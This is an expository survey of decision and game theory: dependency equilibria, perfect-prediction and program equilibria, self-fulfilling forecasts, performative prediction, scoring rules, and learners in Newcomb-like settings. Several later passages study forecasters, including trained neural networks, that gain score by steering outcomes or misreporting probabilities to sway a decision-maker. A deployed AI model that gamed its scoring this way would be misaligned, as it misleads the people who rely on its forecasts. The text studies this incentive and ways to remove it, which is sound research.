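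Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, because whatever Ann believes about Bob when she is told to cooperate, she would do better by defecting.

### Dependency equilibrium

Spohn thinks that any theory of rationality which forbids cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has refuted itself. His remedy had occurred to him in the early 1980s, but he put it aside for two decades because he doubted that it made sense. In a *dependency equilibrium*, every act a that has positive probability satisfies

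Σ P(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ P(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

for every alternative a′, and the same holds for Bob. The only change is that a′ has replaced a behind the bar on the right. Ann now judges each alternative by what that alternative would tell her about Bob, so she is comparing evidential values.

Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get $3 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a lone defector gets $5 while the lone cooperator gets nothing. Suppose that each player cooperates with a probability of 1/2, and that their moves match with a probability of 5/7 whichever move either of them makes. Then

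V(cooperate) = 5/7 × 3 ≈ 2.14

V(defect) = 2/7 × 5 + 5/7 × 1 ≈ 2.14

and since neither act is better, this is a dependency equilibrium. If the moves matched more often than that, cooperation would have the higher value, and an equilibrium could not give defection any positive probability.

If both players are certain to cooperate, the probability that Bob defects given that Ann defects is undefined, because Ann's defection has probability zero. Spohn therefore treats this case as the limit of distributions in which every combination of acts has positive probability. Suppose both players defect with probability ε, each of the two outcomes in which only one player defects has probability ε², and both cooperate otherwise. When ε is 0.01, cooperating is worth almost exactly $3 and defecting about $1.04. As ε shrinks to zero, the values approach $3 and $1. Mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium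 because cooperation is the only act with positive probability in the limit, and it has the higher value.

The same device proves more generally that any pair of pure acts at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The proof puts nearly all the probability on that pair and distributes the small remainder as in the Nash equilibrium. If Ann does something else, she learns that the outcome comes from the remainder, where Bob plays his part of the Nash equilibrium, and nothing she does against that can get her more than the Nash payoff. In Hawk and Dove, both players can therefore play Dove and get 6 each. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the result to games in which the players have private information.

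However, the definition requires only that *some* suitable sequence of distributions exists. If the mismatches had probability ε and mutual defection had probability ε², defecting would be worth nearly $5 in the limit, although the players would end up just as certain of cooperating. Cooperation thus depends on a belief about defection, which neither player expects to see, and their actual behaviour could never confirm that belief. How to treat such cases is partly a matter of choice. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a slightly stricter definition under which some Nash equilibria would no longer count as dependency equilibria.

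### Objections to dependency equilibrium

Spohn's first worry was that the idea is "causal nonsense", because if Ann's act depends on Bob's and Bob's depends on Ann's, each seems to cause the other. He answers that correlated acts may have a common cause. The two prisoners' beliefs and decision-making habits became entangled over their long criminal career, and they need not give up those entangled beliefs when the police put them in separate cells.

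This explains how the correlation could arise, but a causal decision theorist can accept all of it and still defect, because Ann's defection would not change Bob's choice. Spohn allows that the players are free to break the entanglement and that they defect if they do. In *Dependency Equilibria*, a later paper with the same main title, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus decline to take sides between causal and evidential decision theory, though they grant that their concept corresponds naturally to the evidential one. The case for cooperating is therefore no stronger than the case for taking one box.

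There are also a great many dependency equilibria, and some are very bad for the players. Suppose that two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. If they are certain to choose differently, High and Low both have an evidential value of zero for each player, so neither act is better than the other by that measure. This is therefore a dependency equilibrium, even though both players get nothing when they could have had 2 each. A dependency equilibrium guarantees each player only her *security level*, the highest payoff she can ensure with a pure act whatever the others do, which is zero in this game.

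So dependency equilibrium permits cooperation without requiring it. Spohn criticises the simple symmetry argument for the prisoner's dilemma because mutual defection satisfies it equally well, but mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Only a further rule, such as choosing an equilibrium when no other equilibrium is better for every player, would make cooperation the unique answer. Spohn's definition is more general than the symmetry argument because it also covers games in which the players have different options and payoffs.

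### Predictions that are right in all possible worlds

The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny and his colleagues get a single answer by assuming the strong premise on which the correct-prediction rule depends. The premise, as stated in *Contingent free choice* (Fourny 2019), is that the prediction is right in all possible worlds, so it would have been different if the agent had acted differently.

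*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2015) applies this premise to games in which players move in turn. In its simplest example, Peter moves first and can either stop, which leaves both players with 0, or trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or exploit him, which gives her 2 and him −1.

The standard method is *backward induction*, which starts from the last move. Mary would rather have 2 than 1, so she would exploit Peter. Peter foresees this and stops. Both get 0, although both would prefer 1.

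To find the *perfect prediction equilibrium*, the players instead ask which outcome could survive being known in advance:

1. Suppose that both know Mary will exploit Peter. Peter would then stop, because 0 is better than −1, and the outcome would not occur. The prediction defeats itself, so the players rule it out.
2. Two outcomes are left. Stopping gives Peter 0 and trusting Mary gives him 1, so he trusts her.
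3. The only outcome left for Mary is to cooperate.

In longer games, the players reason forward from the first move in the same way. They rule out an outcome if a player on the path to it has another move after which every remaining outcome is better for her than that one. A player chooses a move once every outcome that can still follow it is better for her than every outcome that can still follow her other moves.

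Fourny and colleagues prove that exactly one outcome survives in any finite game in which the players see all earlier moves, chance plays no part and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. This outcome is *Pareto-optimal*, which here means that no other outcome is better for everyone. Suppose two players take turns choosing whether to pocket a growing pot of money or leave it for the other. Under backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar, whereas in the perfect prediction equilibrium the players let the pot grow to the end.

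The third step is hard to accept from Mary's side because, when her turn comes, Peter has already trusted her and she can get 2 by exploiting him. Fourny and colleagues reply that if she were going to exploit Peter, he would have foreseen it and stopped, so she would never have had the move. As with the transparent boxes, this argument supports being someone who cooperates more than it supports cooperating once trusted, and it depends on Peter's foresight. If he always trusts people who will cooperate and spots exploiters with probability d, exploiters average 2(1 − d), which is less than the cooperators' 1 only if d is above 1/2.

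### The same idea for simultaneous moves

Fourny calls the counterpart for simultaneous games the *perfectly transparent equilibrium*. The players remove every outcome that gives somebody less than her security level, since she would act differently if she foresaw it. They then recalculate the security levels from the remaining outcomes and repeat. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee herself $1 by defecting, which removes the two outcomes in which a lone cooperator gets nothing. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection remain, so cooperating now guarantees $3, which removes mutual defection.

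One of Fourny's larger examples, with the acts renamed, has no such symmetry.

| | Bob plays Left | Bob plays Centre | Bob plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Ann plays Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Ann plays Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Ann can guarantee herself 5 by playing Bottom, and Bob can guarantee himself 3 by playing Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: Top–Left, Bottom–Centre and Bottom–Right. In the second round, Top guarantees Ann 6, because Top–Left is the only outcome left in that row, and Left likewise guarantees Bob 8. Both outcomes in the bottom row give Bob less than 8, so only Top–Left remains, and the players get 6 and 8. In the Nash equilibrium, Bottom–Right, they get 5 and 6. But to reach Top–Left, Ann has to forgo Bottom, which would pay her more than Top whatever Bob did.

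If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, the procedure cannot stop while more than one outcome remains. If a round removes nothing, Ann's security level must equal the lowest payoff she has left, so every act she has left could give her that payoff. Only one outcome gives her that payoff, so she has only one act left. The same reasoning applies to Bob, so only one outcome remains.

Pareto-optimality is even easier to prove. Any outcome that was better for both players than the surviving outcome would also have met every security level that the survivor met, so the procedure would never have removed it.

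Sometimes the elimination process removes every outcome. In Hawk and Dove, the first round removes the outcome in which both play Hawk. Playing Hawk then appears to guarantee 7, since the other player's only remaining reply is Dove. The next round therefore removes every outcome in which either player gets less than 7, which leaves none because no outcome gives 7 to both. The correct-prediction rule avoids this problem in this symmetric game because it only compares 6 for two Doves with 0 for two Hawks. When a symmetric game does have a perfectly transparent equilibrium, the two approaches agree.

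Fourny points out that the players need only *believe* that they predict each other in all possible worlds. This belief is enough to explain what they do, but Ann earns nothing by cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma if Bob does not share it.

### Players who may be found out

Players who can sometimes detect what the others are about to do fall between independent choice and perfect prediction. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call such players *translucent*. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued brings a large penalty p. Each firm has to discuss the decision with its board, and the discussion leaks with probability ε. A firm that believes the other will sue only if it hears of a planned lawsuit expects to gain r and lose εp by suing. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, a leak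 probability above 5% is enough to deter both firms from suing.

Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, work out how likely detection must be for a player who intends to cooperate. She believes that the other player will cooperate with probability β. She also believes that if she switches to defecting, the other will notice with probability α and defect too. Defecting therefore lowers her probability that the other cooperates from β to (1 − α)β. With the payoffs of $3, $0, $5 and $1,

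Cooperating is worth 3β

Defecting is worth 5(1 − α)β + 1 − (1 − α)β = 1 + 4(1 − α)β

and cooperating is at least as good when

α ≥ (1 + β) / 4β.

If she is sure that the other player intends to cooperate, the detection probability must be at least 50% for cooperation to be worthwhile. If she thinks it 80% likely, the figure rises to about 56%. If she thinks it less than one-third likely, she would do better to take the safe $1, even if detection were certain.

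Capraro and Halpern use a simpler dilemma, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other a benefit b. Cooperating is worthwhile when αβb is at least c. With a cost of 1, a benefit of 4 and β at 80%, a detection probability α of about 31% is enough. The formula fits experiments in which people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and the cost smaller.

Causal decision theorists can accept these calculations, since a player's change of plan, if detected, causes the other player to change her act. But the calculations can't justify cooperation between prisoners in separate cells, who can't detect each other's changes of plan. Capraro and Halpern face the same difficulty with laboratory games, in which strangers play anonymously over computers. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life into the laboratory, where those beliefs are "arguably inappropriate". That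 may well explain why people cooperate there, but it does not show that they are right to do so.

Without assumptions about α and β, translucency rules out very little. Halpern and Pass assume that the players are rational, that each believes the others would still be rational if she switched acts, that each believes the others believe this, and so on. The players can then choose any act that survives repeated removal of *minimax dominated* acts. An act is minimax dominated if its best possible payoff is below the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperation survives because it can pay $3, while defecting can pay as little as $1. Defection also survives.

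### Players that read each other's code

In a *program equilibrium*, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named in 2004, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an act. The simplest program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program is an exact copy and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get $3, and a player who submitted anything else could get at most $1. But a single extra space in one copy would make both programs defect.

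A less fragile program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The statement that both cooperate is therefore true if it is provable, and by the theorem, it is provable. Löb's theorem also led to the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but the proof here is benign. Another program cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. A program that always defects against it averages 1 + 4ε dollars, which is less than $3 if ε is below 1/2.

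Each player can influence the other's act by submitting a different program, so the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Like the other concepts, it allows many outcomes. As Spohn and colleagues report, Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what she could secure against opponents trying to minimize her payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, these include the payoffs from mutual defection.

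### How the concepts differ

| Concept | What a player supposes about an act she does not take | Can the result be worse for everyone than another outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| **Nash equilibrium** | The others would have acted the same | Yes |
| **Correlated equilibrium** | The others would have acted the same, with the probabilities suggested by the act she does take | Yes |
| **Dependency equilibrium** | It would be evidence of different acts by the others | Yes |
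| **Perfect prediction equilibrium** (moves in turn) | The others would have foreseen it and responded | No |
| **Perfectly transparent equilibrium** (simultaneous moves) | The others would have foreseen it and responded | No, but there may be no equilibrium |
| **Translucent players** | The others might have detected the change and responded | Yes |
| **Program equilibrium** | The other program would have been the same, but might have chosen differently on reading hers | Yes |

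## Beliefs and forecasts that make themselves true, and what learners settle on

In the problems so far, the agent chooses an act and someone else predicts it. When a newspaper publishes an economic forecast, or a nervous speaker predicts how a speech will go, the prediction helps bring about the outcome, so the prediction is also a choice.

Let R(x) be the outcome that follows if the forecaster announces x. The forecast is accurate when R(x) = x, so the accurate forecasts are the fixed points of R. There may be none, one or several.

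### Can a public forecast be accurate?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible, because people would react to them. If farmers hear that a surplus will lower the price of wheat, they plant less, and the price may rise instead. The forecaster can allow for this reaction, but the farmers will then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) describes how this regress led people to believe that correct public forecasts might be impossible in the social sciences.

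Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon in a paper of the same year, found a way around the regress. Simon's subject was elections, in which a forecast can help the leading candidate (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). The argument needs two conditions: the outcome must lie between fixed limits, and R must be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version for a quantity between 0 and 1:

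1. If the forecaster announces 0, the outcome is at least 0, so R(x) − x is zero or positive there.
2. If the forecaster announces 1, the outcome is at most 1, so R(x) − x is zero or negative there.
3. Since R is continuous, R(x) − x must equal zero somewhere between the two, and a forecast of that value comes true.

For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which is related to but simpler than the Kakutani theorem Halpern used for ratifiable acts.

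The theorem does not imply that repeated adjustment will find the accurate forecast. Suppose that a candidate's share of the vote is 75% minus half the forecast share. The accurate forecast is 50%. A forecaster who starts at 60% and keeps replacing the forecast with the result it would produce gets 45%, then 52.5%, then 48.75%, approaching 50%. If voters react three times as strongly, so that the share is 125% minus one and a half times the forecast, the accurate forecast is still 50%. But a forecaster who starts at 52% gets 47%, then 54.5%, then 43.25%, moving further from 50%. Someone who knows R can solve for the fixed point directly in both cases.

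R is hard for a forecaster to know. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster must know how far people will believe the forecast, since a forecast that is only partly believed has a different fixed point. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a forecast that is statistically correct given the data behind it may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data.

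Continuity is also doubtful, and Harel (2026) collects several objections to it in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. In a town with ten voters and two candidates, a candidate's share can take only eleven values, so it cannot change continuously. Newspapers round their figures, and shoppers treat $40 very differently from $39.99. Gaps as small as one vote or a rounding error seem harmless, because a forecast that close is good enough. Abrupt reactions are a more serious problem. If a candidate loses whenever forecast to win, because supporters stay home, and wins whenever forecast to lose, because they turn out, neither forecast is accurate. Harel also notes that people sometimes set out to prove a forecast wrong, like the contrary agent with the transparent boxes.

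### A bank run

Where several accurate forecasts exist, the theorem gives no reason to prefer one to another. Suppose a bank has 1,000 depositors with $100 each. It has lent out most of the money and could raise only $60,000 by selling everything today. A newspaper announces what share of the depositors will withdraw their money today.

A hundred depositors need their money whatever the newspaper predicts. The other 900 withdraw only if the forecast is high enough to frighten them. The most nervous do so if it is just above 20%, the calmest hold out until it reaches 60%, and the rest are spread evenly in between. The response is therefore

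R(x) = 10% if x is at most 20%

R(x) = 2.25x − 35% if x is between 20% and 60%

R(x) = 100% if x is at least 60%.

If the newspaper predicts 10%, only the hundred people who need their money withdraw it, and the bank survives. If it predicts 100%, everyone withdraws, and the depositors lose a total of $40,000. Both forecasts are accurate. There is a third fixed point at 28%, but the newspaper would have to predict it exactly, because even a slight error there produces a larger one.

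Palacio-Vera uses *trackers* for people who do what they expect others to do, as in bank runs, and *hermits* for people who do the opposite, as in traffic jams. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster completely, announcing a forecast determines what people will do. A public forecast can therefore be correct even when no correct private forecast is possible, and the forecaster's main difficulty is being believed.

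### Choosing among accurate beliefs

A newspaper that wants to tell the truth and also cares about the depositors should predict 10%. Abram Demski generalises this policy in *FixDT* (2023), short for fixed-point decision theory, and credits most of the ideas to others, above all Scott Garrabrant. One of his examples is the magical railway platform in the Harry Potter books, which people can reach only if they believe they can walk through the wall. An agent with ordinary probabilities gets through only if it happens to start with the right belief.

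A FixDT agent instead starts with a function f, which gives the probabilities that would be correct if the agent adopted any given set of probabilities. It then settles on probabilities that meet two constraints:

- *Epistemic constraint*: the probabilities must be a fixed point of f, so that adopting them does not make them wrong.
- *Instrumental constraint*: among the fixed points, the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

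Demski requires f to be continuous so that the agent always has a fixed point to choose. Without continuity there may be none, as with a sentence that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 1/2. If the agent does so, the sentence is true and the probability should be 1; otherwise it is false and the probability should be 0. No probability is right. If f instead falls steeply around 1/2 but without a jump, it has a fixed point near 1/2. Demski interprets this smoothing as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself.

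Actions can be treated as a case of self-fulfilling belief. Suppose a robot's motor turns on when the robot is confident that it will. Then "the motor will turn on" and "the motor will stay off" are both self-fulfilling, and the robot acts by choosing which to believe. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agent that believes the other player's probability of cooperating is tied to its own can settle on a fixed point where both probably cooperate.

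FixDT therefore resembles the correct-prediction rule, since it compares only cases in which the belief is accurate and chooses the best of them. As with that rule, the result depends on whether the connection is real, and an agent that wrongly believes it is will cooperate with someone who may defect.

### Attracting and repelling fixed points

Demski doubts that an agent could learn f from experience, because the agent sees only what happens after the belief it adopts, not what would have happened had it adopted another.

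Suppose the newspaper is unsure how depositors respond to its forecast. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses, the true function R and one in which the outcome is always halfway between the forecast and 100%. When it averages them, 100% is the only fixed point left, so it predicts 100% and everyone withdraws. Both hypotheses implied that a forecast of 100% would have this result, so the newspaper has no reason to trust either of them less. It could keep making accurate, ruinous forecasts forever without discovering that 10% would also have been accurate.

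Some fixed points are easier to learn than others. A fixed point *attracts* if a forecast slightly away from it produces an outcome closer to it, and *repels* if the outcome is further away. With a single quantity and a smooth response, a fixed point attracts if the slope of R there is between −1 and 1, and repels if the slope is below −1 or above 1. In the bank example, the fixed point at 28% repels because the slope there is 2.25. If a newspaper first forecasts 27% and then repeatedly adopts the latest outcome as its next forecast, its forecasts fall to about 26%, 23%, 17% and then 10%. If it starts at 29%, they rise to about 30%, 33%, 39%, 54%, 86% and then 100%.

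Learning therefore favours hypotheses that pull the forecast towards an attracting fixed point, because the outcomes are always a little closer to that point than the forecasts were. Near a repelling fixed point, hypotheses that pull the forecast towards it do badly, even though a forecast exactly at that point would be accurate.

Whether forecasts move toward a fixed point depends on how people respond to forecasts near it, not on how good the outcome is. Demski imagines a news network that finds about 5% more bank runs each week than it forecast. A forecast of zero would be accurate and lead to by far the best outcome, but honest reporters who start above zero move further away from it. If they forecast 20 runs, 21 happen, so they raise their forecast to 21, which leads to about 22, and the figures keep rising.

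The network could tell its reporters to cut every honest figure by 10%. A cautious estimate of 20 would then appear as 18 and lead to about 19 runs, so the figures would fall. Demski objects that the published figures are no longer honest probabilities, and that viewers who notice the policy will add the missing runs back. Demski offers these arguments as reasons for pessimism about FixDT, not as a proof that learning must fail.

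### Stable and optimal forecasts

Machine learning researchers have studied the same problem under the name *performative prediction*, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). If a bank's model predicts that a borrower is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank later trains a new model on its records, those records partly reflect the old model's predictions.

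Let L(a, p) be the average loss of model a on the data that people produce when model p is in use. Perdomo and colleagues define two standards:

- A model a is *performatively stable* if L(a, a) is no higher than L(b, a) for any alternative b.
- A model a is *performatively optimal* if L(a, a) is no higher than L(b, b) for any alternative b.

If we treat a loss as a negative payoff, so that u(a, p) = −L(a, p), a stable model passes the ratifiability test for a perfect predictor, and the correct-prediction rule picks an optimal model. One important difference from Newcomb's problem is that the model in use *causes* the data, so causal decision theorists should also prefer the optimal model. They can do so without claiming that a past prediction would have been different.

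The two standards come apart in a simple example from the paper. A forecaster announces the chance that a biased coin will land heads. If the announcement is 50% + θ, the true chance is 60% + θ/4, so a higher forecast makes heads somewhat more likely. The loss is the squared difference between the announced probability and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the announcement in use is 50% + φ, the expected loss from a forecast of 50% + θ is

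L(θ, φ) = 0.25 − 2(0.1 + φ/4)θ + θ².

We find the stable forecast by holding φ fixed, minimising the loss over θ, and then setting φ equal to θ. This gives θ = 0.1 + θ/4, so θ is about 0.133. We find the optimal forecast by setting φ equal to θ before minimising. The loss becomes 0.25 − 0.2θ + 0.5θ², which is lowest when θ is 0.2.

| Forecast | Announced chance | True chance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
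| **Stable** | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| **Optimal** | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The optimal forecast is wrong by five percentage points. It has a lower loss than an accurate one because it pushes the coin's probability of heads further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects into *learning*, fitting the present data better, and *steering*, changing the data. Moving the forecast from 63.3% to 70% worsens the fit to the present data by about 0.0044, but the change in the coin lowers the loss by about 0.0067. Someone who looks only at the data from the stable forecast will see the worse fit but not the gain from changing the coin. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce give no reason to change them.

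Ordinary retraining finds the stable forecast. If the forecaster starts at θ = 0 and repeatedly fits the latest data, θ goes to 0.1, 0.125 and 0.13125, and each refit leaves a quarter of the previous distance to the stable value. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges whenever the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is smooth and rises steeply enough around its minimum. Under further conditions on the loss, every stable model is close to every optimal one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that without such conditions, stable models can be far from optimal.

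*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that people who deploy a model usually want the optimal one, but researchers often look for a stable one instead. A stable model is easier to find and to check. Its user can collect data and see whether another model fits them better, but generally has to deploy the other model to learn whether it would perform better in use.

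### Why rewarding accuracy is not enough

Forecasters are often scored with a *proper scoring rule*, which gives an honest forecast the highest expected score. Two examples are squared error and the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Honest forecasts are guaranteed to score best only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explained that a forecaster who can influence the outcome gains points both by being more accurate and by making the outcome more predictable.

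The second incentive can outweigh the first. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) models an event whose probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. Suppose the probability would be 60% without a forecast and moves halfway. The only accurate forecast is then 60%, with an expected squared error of 0.24. If the forecaster announces 100%, the probability rises to 80% and the expected error falls to 0.20. The forecast with the lowest expected error is therefore overconfident by 20 points.

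Limiting the forecaster to accurate forecasts doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose that the newspaper has to give every depositor the same probability of withdrawing, and that we average its squared error over all of them. The accurate forecast of 10% has an error of

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

because it cannot identify the hundred people who need their money. The accurate forecast of 100% has an error of zero. A newspaper that cared only about its score would cause the run.

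Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study a training method that ignores the forecast's influence on the outcome. The forecaster then has no reward for steering the outcome and is drawn to fixed points, but the training doesn't favour the better fixed point. In the bank example, a newspaper that ignored its own influence would end up at 10% if it started below 28%, and at 100% if it started above.

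### Forecasters who compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) takes a different approach for cases where a forecast affects the outcome only through the decision of whoever asked for it. The decision-maker can ask what would happen after each available action. A forecast that takes the action as given cannot affect what happens after that action, but it can still affect which action the decision-maker chooses.

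Hudson illustrates this with an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Action 1 has a 50% chance of a good outcome, and action 2 has a 25% chance. An expert's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she is honest, the decision-maker takes action 1, and her expected score is about −0.69. If she falsely claims that action 1 has only a 20% chance of success, the decision-maker takes action 2. Her expected score rises to about −0.56, because failure after action 2 is easier to predict than either outcome after action 1. Her lie about action 1 doesn't lower her score, because nobody tries that action. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single expert can prevent this incentive to lie if the rule treats all outcomes alike and the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best.

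Hudson's solution is to ask two or more experts and pay each one her own score minus the average score of the others. The payments always add up to zero. If an easier question raises everyone's score by the same amount, nobody gains, so the experts have no reason to steer the decision.

Suppose both experts tell the lie about action 1. Their scores are equal, so each is paid nothing. If one of them now reports the true 50%, and the decision-maker trusts the more favourable report about each action, she takes action 1. The honest expert scores about −0.69 and the other about −0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22 and the other loses the same amount. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium here, the decision-maker takes the action she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and all the experts report honestly on that action. Among scoring rules that treat all experts alike, all actions alike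 and all outcomes alike, only those with zero-sum payments can guarantee this.

The proofs assume all the experts know the true probabilities. Hudson also trained neural networks as forecasters in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without the zero-sum payments, the networks became more accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's gains levelled off. With the payments, accuracy improved for all the actions and the gains kept growing. Networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision mostly stopped once they were trained with the payments.

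The decision-maker now selects the outcome by her own preferences, so the forecasters no longer select it for its predictability. A central bank could use this method to compare a deposit guarantee with doing nothing, as long as it kept the forecasts private. The method would not help a newspaper, whose forecasts affect the bank through many separate decisions by depositors.

### Learning in Newcomb-like environments

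An agent may also learn by trial and error, without forming any view about what predicts what. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study what such an agent ends up doing when others respond to its habits. Their practical example is a self-driving car. On any one day, driving carefully avoids accidents with little downside. But if other drivers know that cars of this type are always careful, they cut in front, which makes careful driving slower and less safe than it seemed.

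In the standard model of such learning, the reward depends on the agent's situation and its act. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the reward and the next situation can also depend on the agent's *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses its acts in each situation. The environment can respond to these probabilities even when the agent happens to choose an unlikely act.

The agents in the paper are *value-based*, meaning that they estimate the reward that follows each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such an agent's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate as it does, the policy it converges to is ratifiable. If that policy still included an act that yields less reward than some other act, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference and the agent would change its policy, which contradicts the assumption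 that the policy had converged.

Their version of Newcomb's problem uses small numbers. Let x be the agent's probability of taking one box, and let the predictor fill the opaque box with the same probability. Taking one box then pays 10x on average, and taking both pays 10x + 5. The whole policy earns

x · 10x + (1 − x) · (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

which is highest when x is 1. But at every x the agent finds that taking both boxes pays 5 more. If it converges, it converges to taking both boxes and earns 5, when always taking one would have earned 10.

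An agent that stops experimenting early enough may keep taking one box, because it never finds out that taking both would pay more. Bell and colleagues also mention earlier work on learners that assign values to policies instead of acts. Those learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential value among those they consider. The reading of "best given that the prediction is correct" that a learner ends up following therefore depends on whether it assigns values to acts or to policies.

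A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the agent's probabilities, but the agent may never reach it. In Death in Damascus without the fare, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner can never settle on this policy, because it nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value and tries the others only occasionally. At any moment it is almost certain to go to one particular city, and Death, who knows its policy, is almost certain to be there.

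Another common type, the *softmax* learner, chooses acts with higher estimates more often and gradually makes its choices less random. It can learn to mix. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version in which the reward is 10 for surviving and 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. They reduced the randomness at different speeds, with at least 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds at each speed. The learner reliably found this policy when the randomness fell slowly enough, and less often when it fell faster.

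Slowness is not always enough for a learner to converge. In Bell and colleagues' *Repellor Problem*, the agent has three acts, and the only ratifiable policy gives each a probability of 1/3. This policy is a repelling fixed point, so experience pushes a softmax learner away whenever it comes close. They prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

They suspect that the same thing happens in a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities. In five runs with each type of learner, the policy did not settle. Learners that nearly always took the act with the highest estimate went through longer and longer cycles. Failing to converge may not do much harm in this game, because the only ratifiable policy, playing each move a third of the time, averages −3 per round. An agent that always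 played rock would draw every round, but it can't settle there because it would discover that paper beats an opponent who always plays rock.

### Settling on a mixture

Much of this work assumed that the environment responds continuously to forecasts, but real environments often do not. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the students' actual chances jump at the cutoff. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that continuity is unnecessary if the forecaster may randomise. Known learning methods then efficiently find forecasts that are right on average, even within many different groups, no matter how people respond. The result allows forecasts to influence the outcomes but not the facts on which the forecaster bases them.

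Forecasts that are right on average can still be about as bad as any available. In Perdomo's example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single forecast is accurate. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a figure just above it is right on average, with a squared error of about 0.25. A forecast of 0% or 100% is off by one point, but its squared error is only 0.01. Always announcing the same number, whatever the number, never gives a noticeably larger squared error than alternating does.

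*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the result to forecasts that influence everything in the data. The proof concerns a learner's *regret*, which is its total loss minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. Many standard methods, including gradient descent, keep the average regret per round close to zero in the long run. If a learner does this, a random choice among all the models it has used is close to performatively stable. This result requires no assumption about how people respond.

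In one example, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who always predicts the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong every time. One who announces the average of all past outcomes soon stays close to 1/2, because each outcome pushes the average back towards 1/2. The mixture of these forecasts is nearly stable, although no single forecast is stable.

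Randomising also avoids a computational problem. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, when people respond strongly, finding a single stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in general, for which no efficient method is known. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a method that finds a stable mixture while deploying exponentially fewer models. This matters because deploying a new model often takes far more resources than collecting data.

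Regret compares models on the data that the learner's own models produced, so it holds people's responses fixed, just as ratifiability holds the prediction fixed. A learner can therefore have no regret and never discover that a different model would have led people to behave in a way that suited it better.
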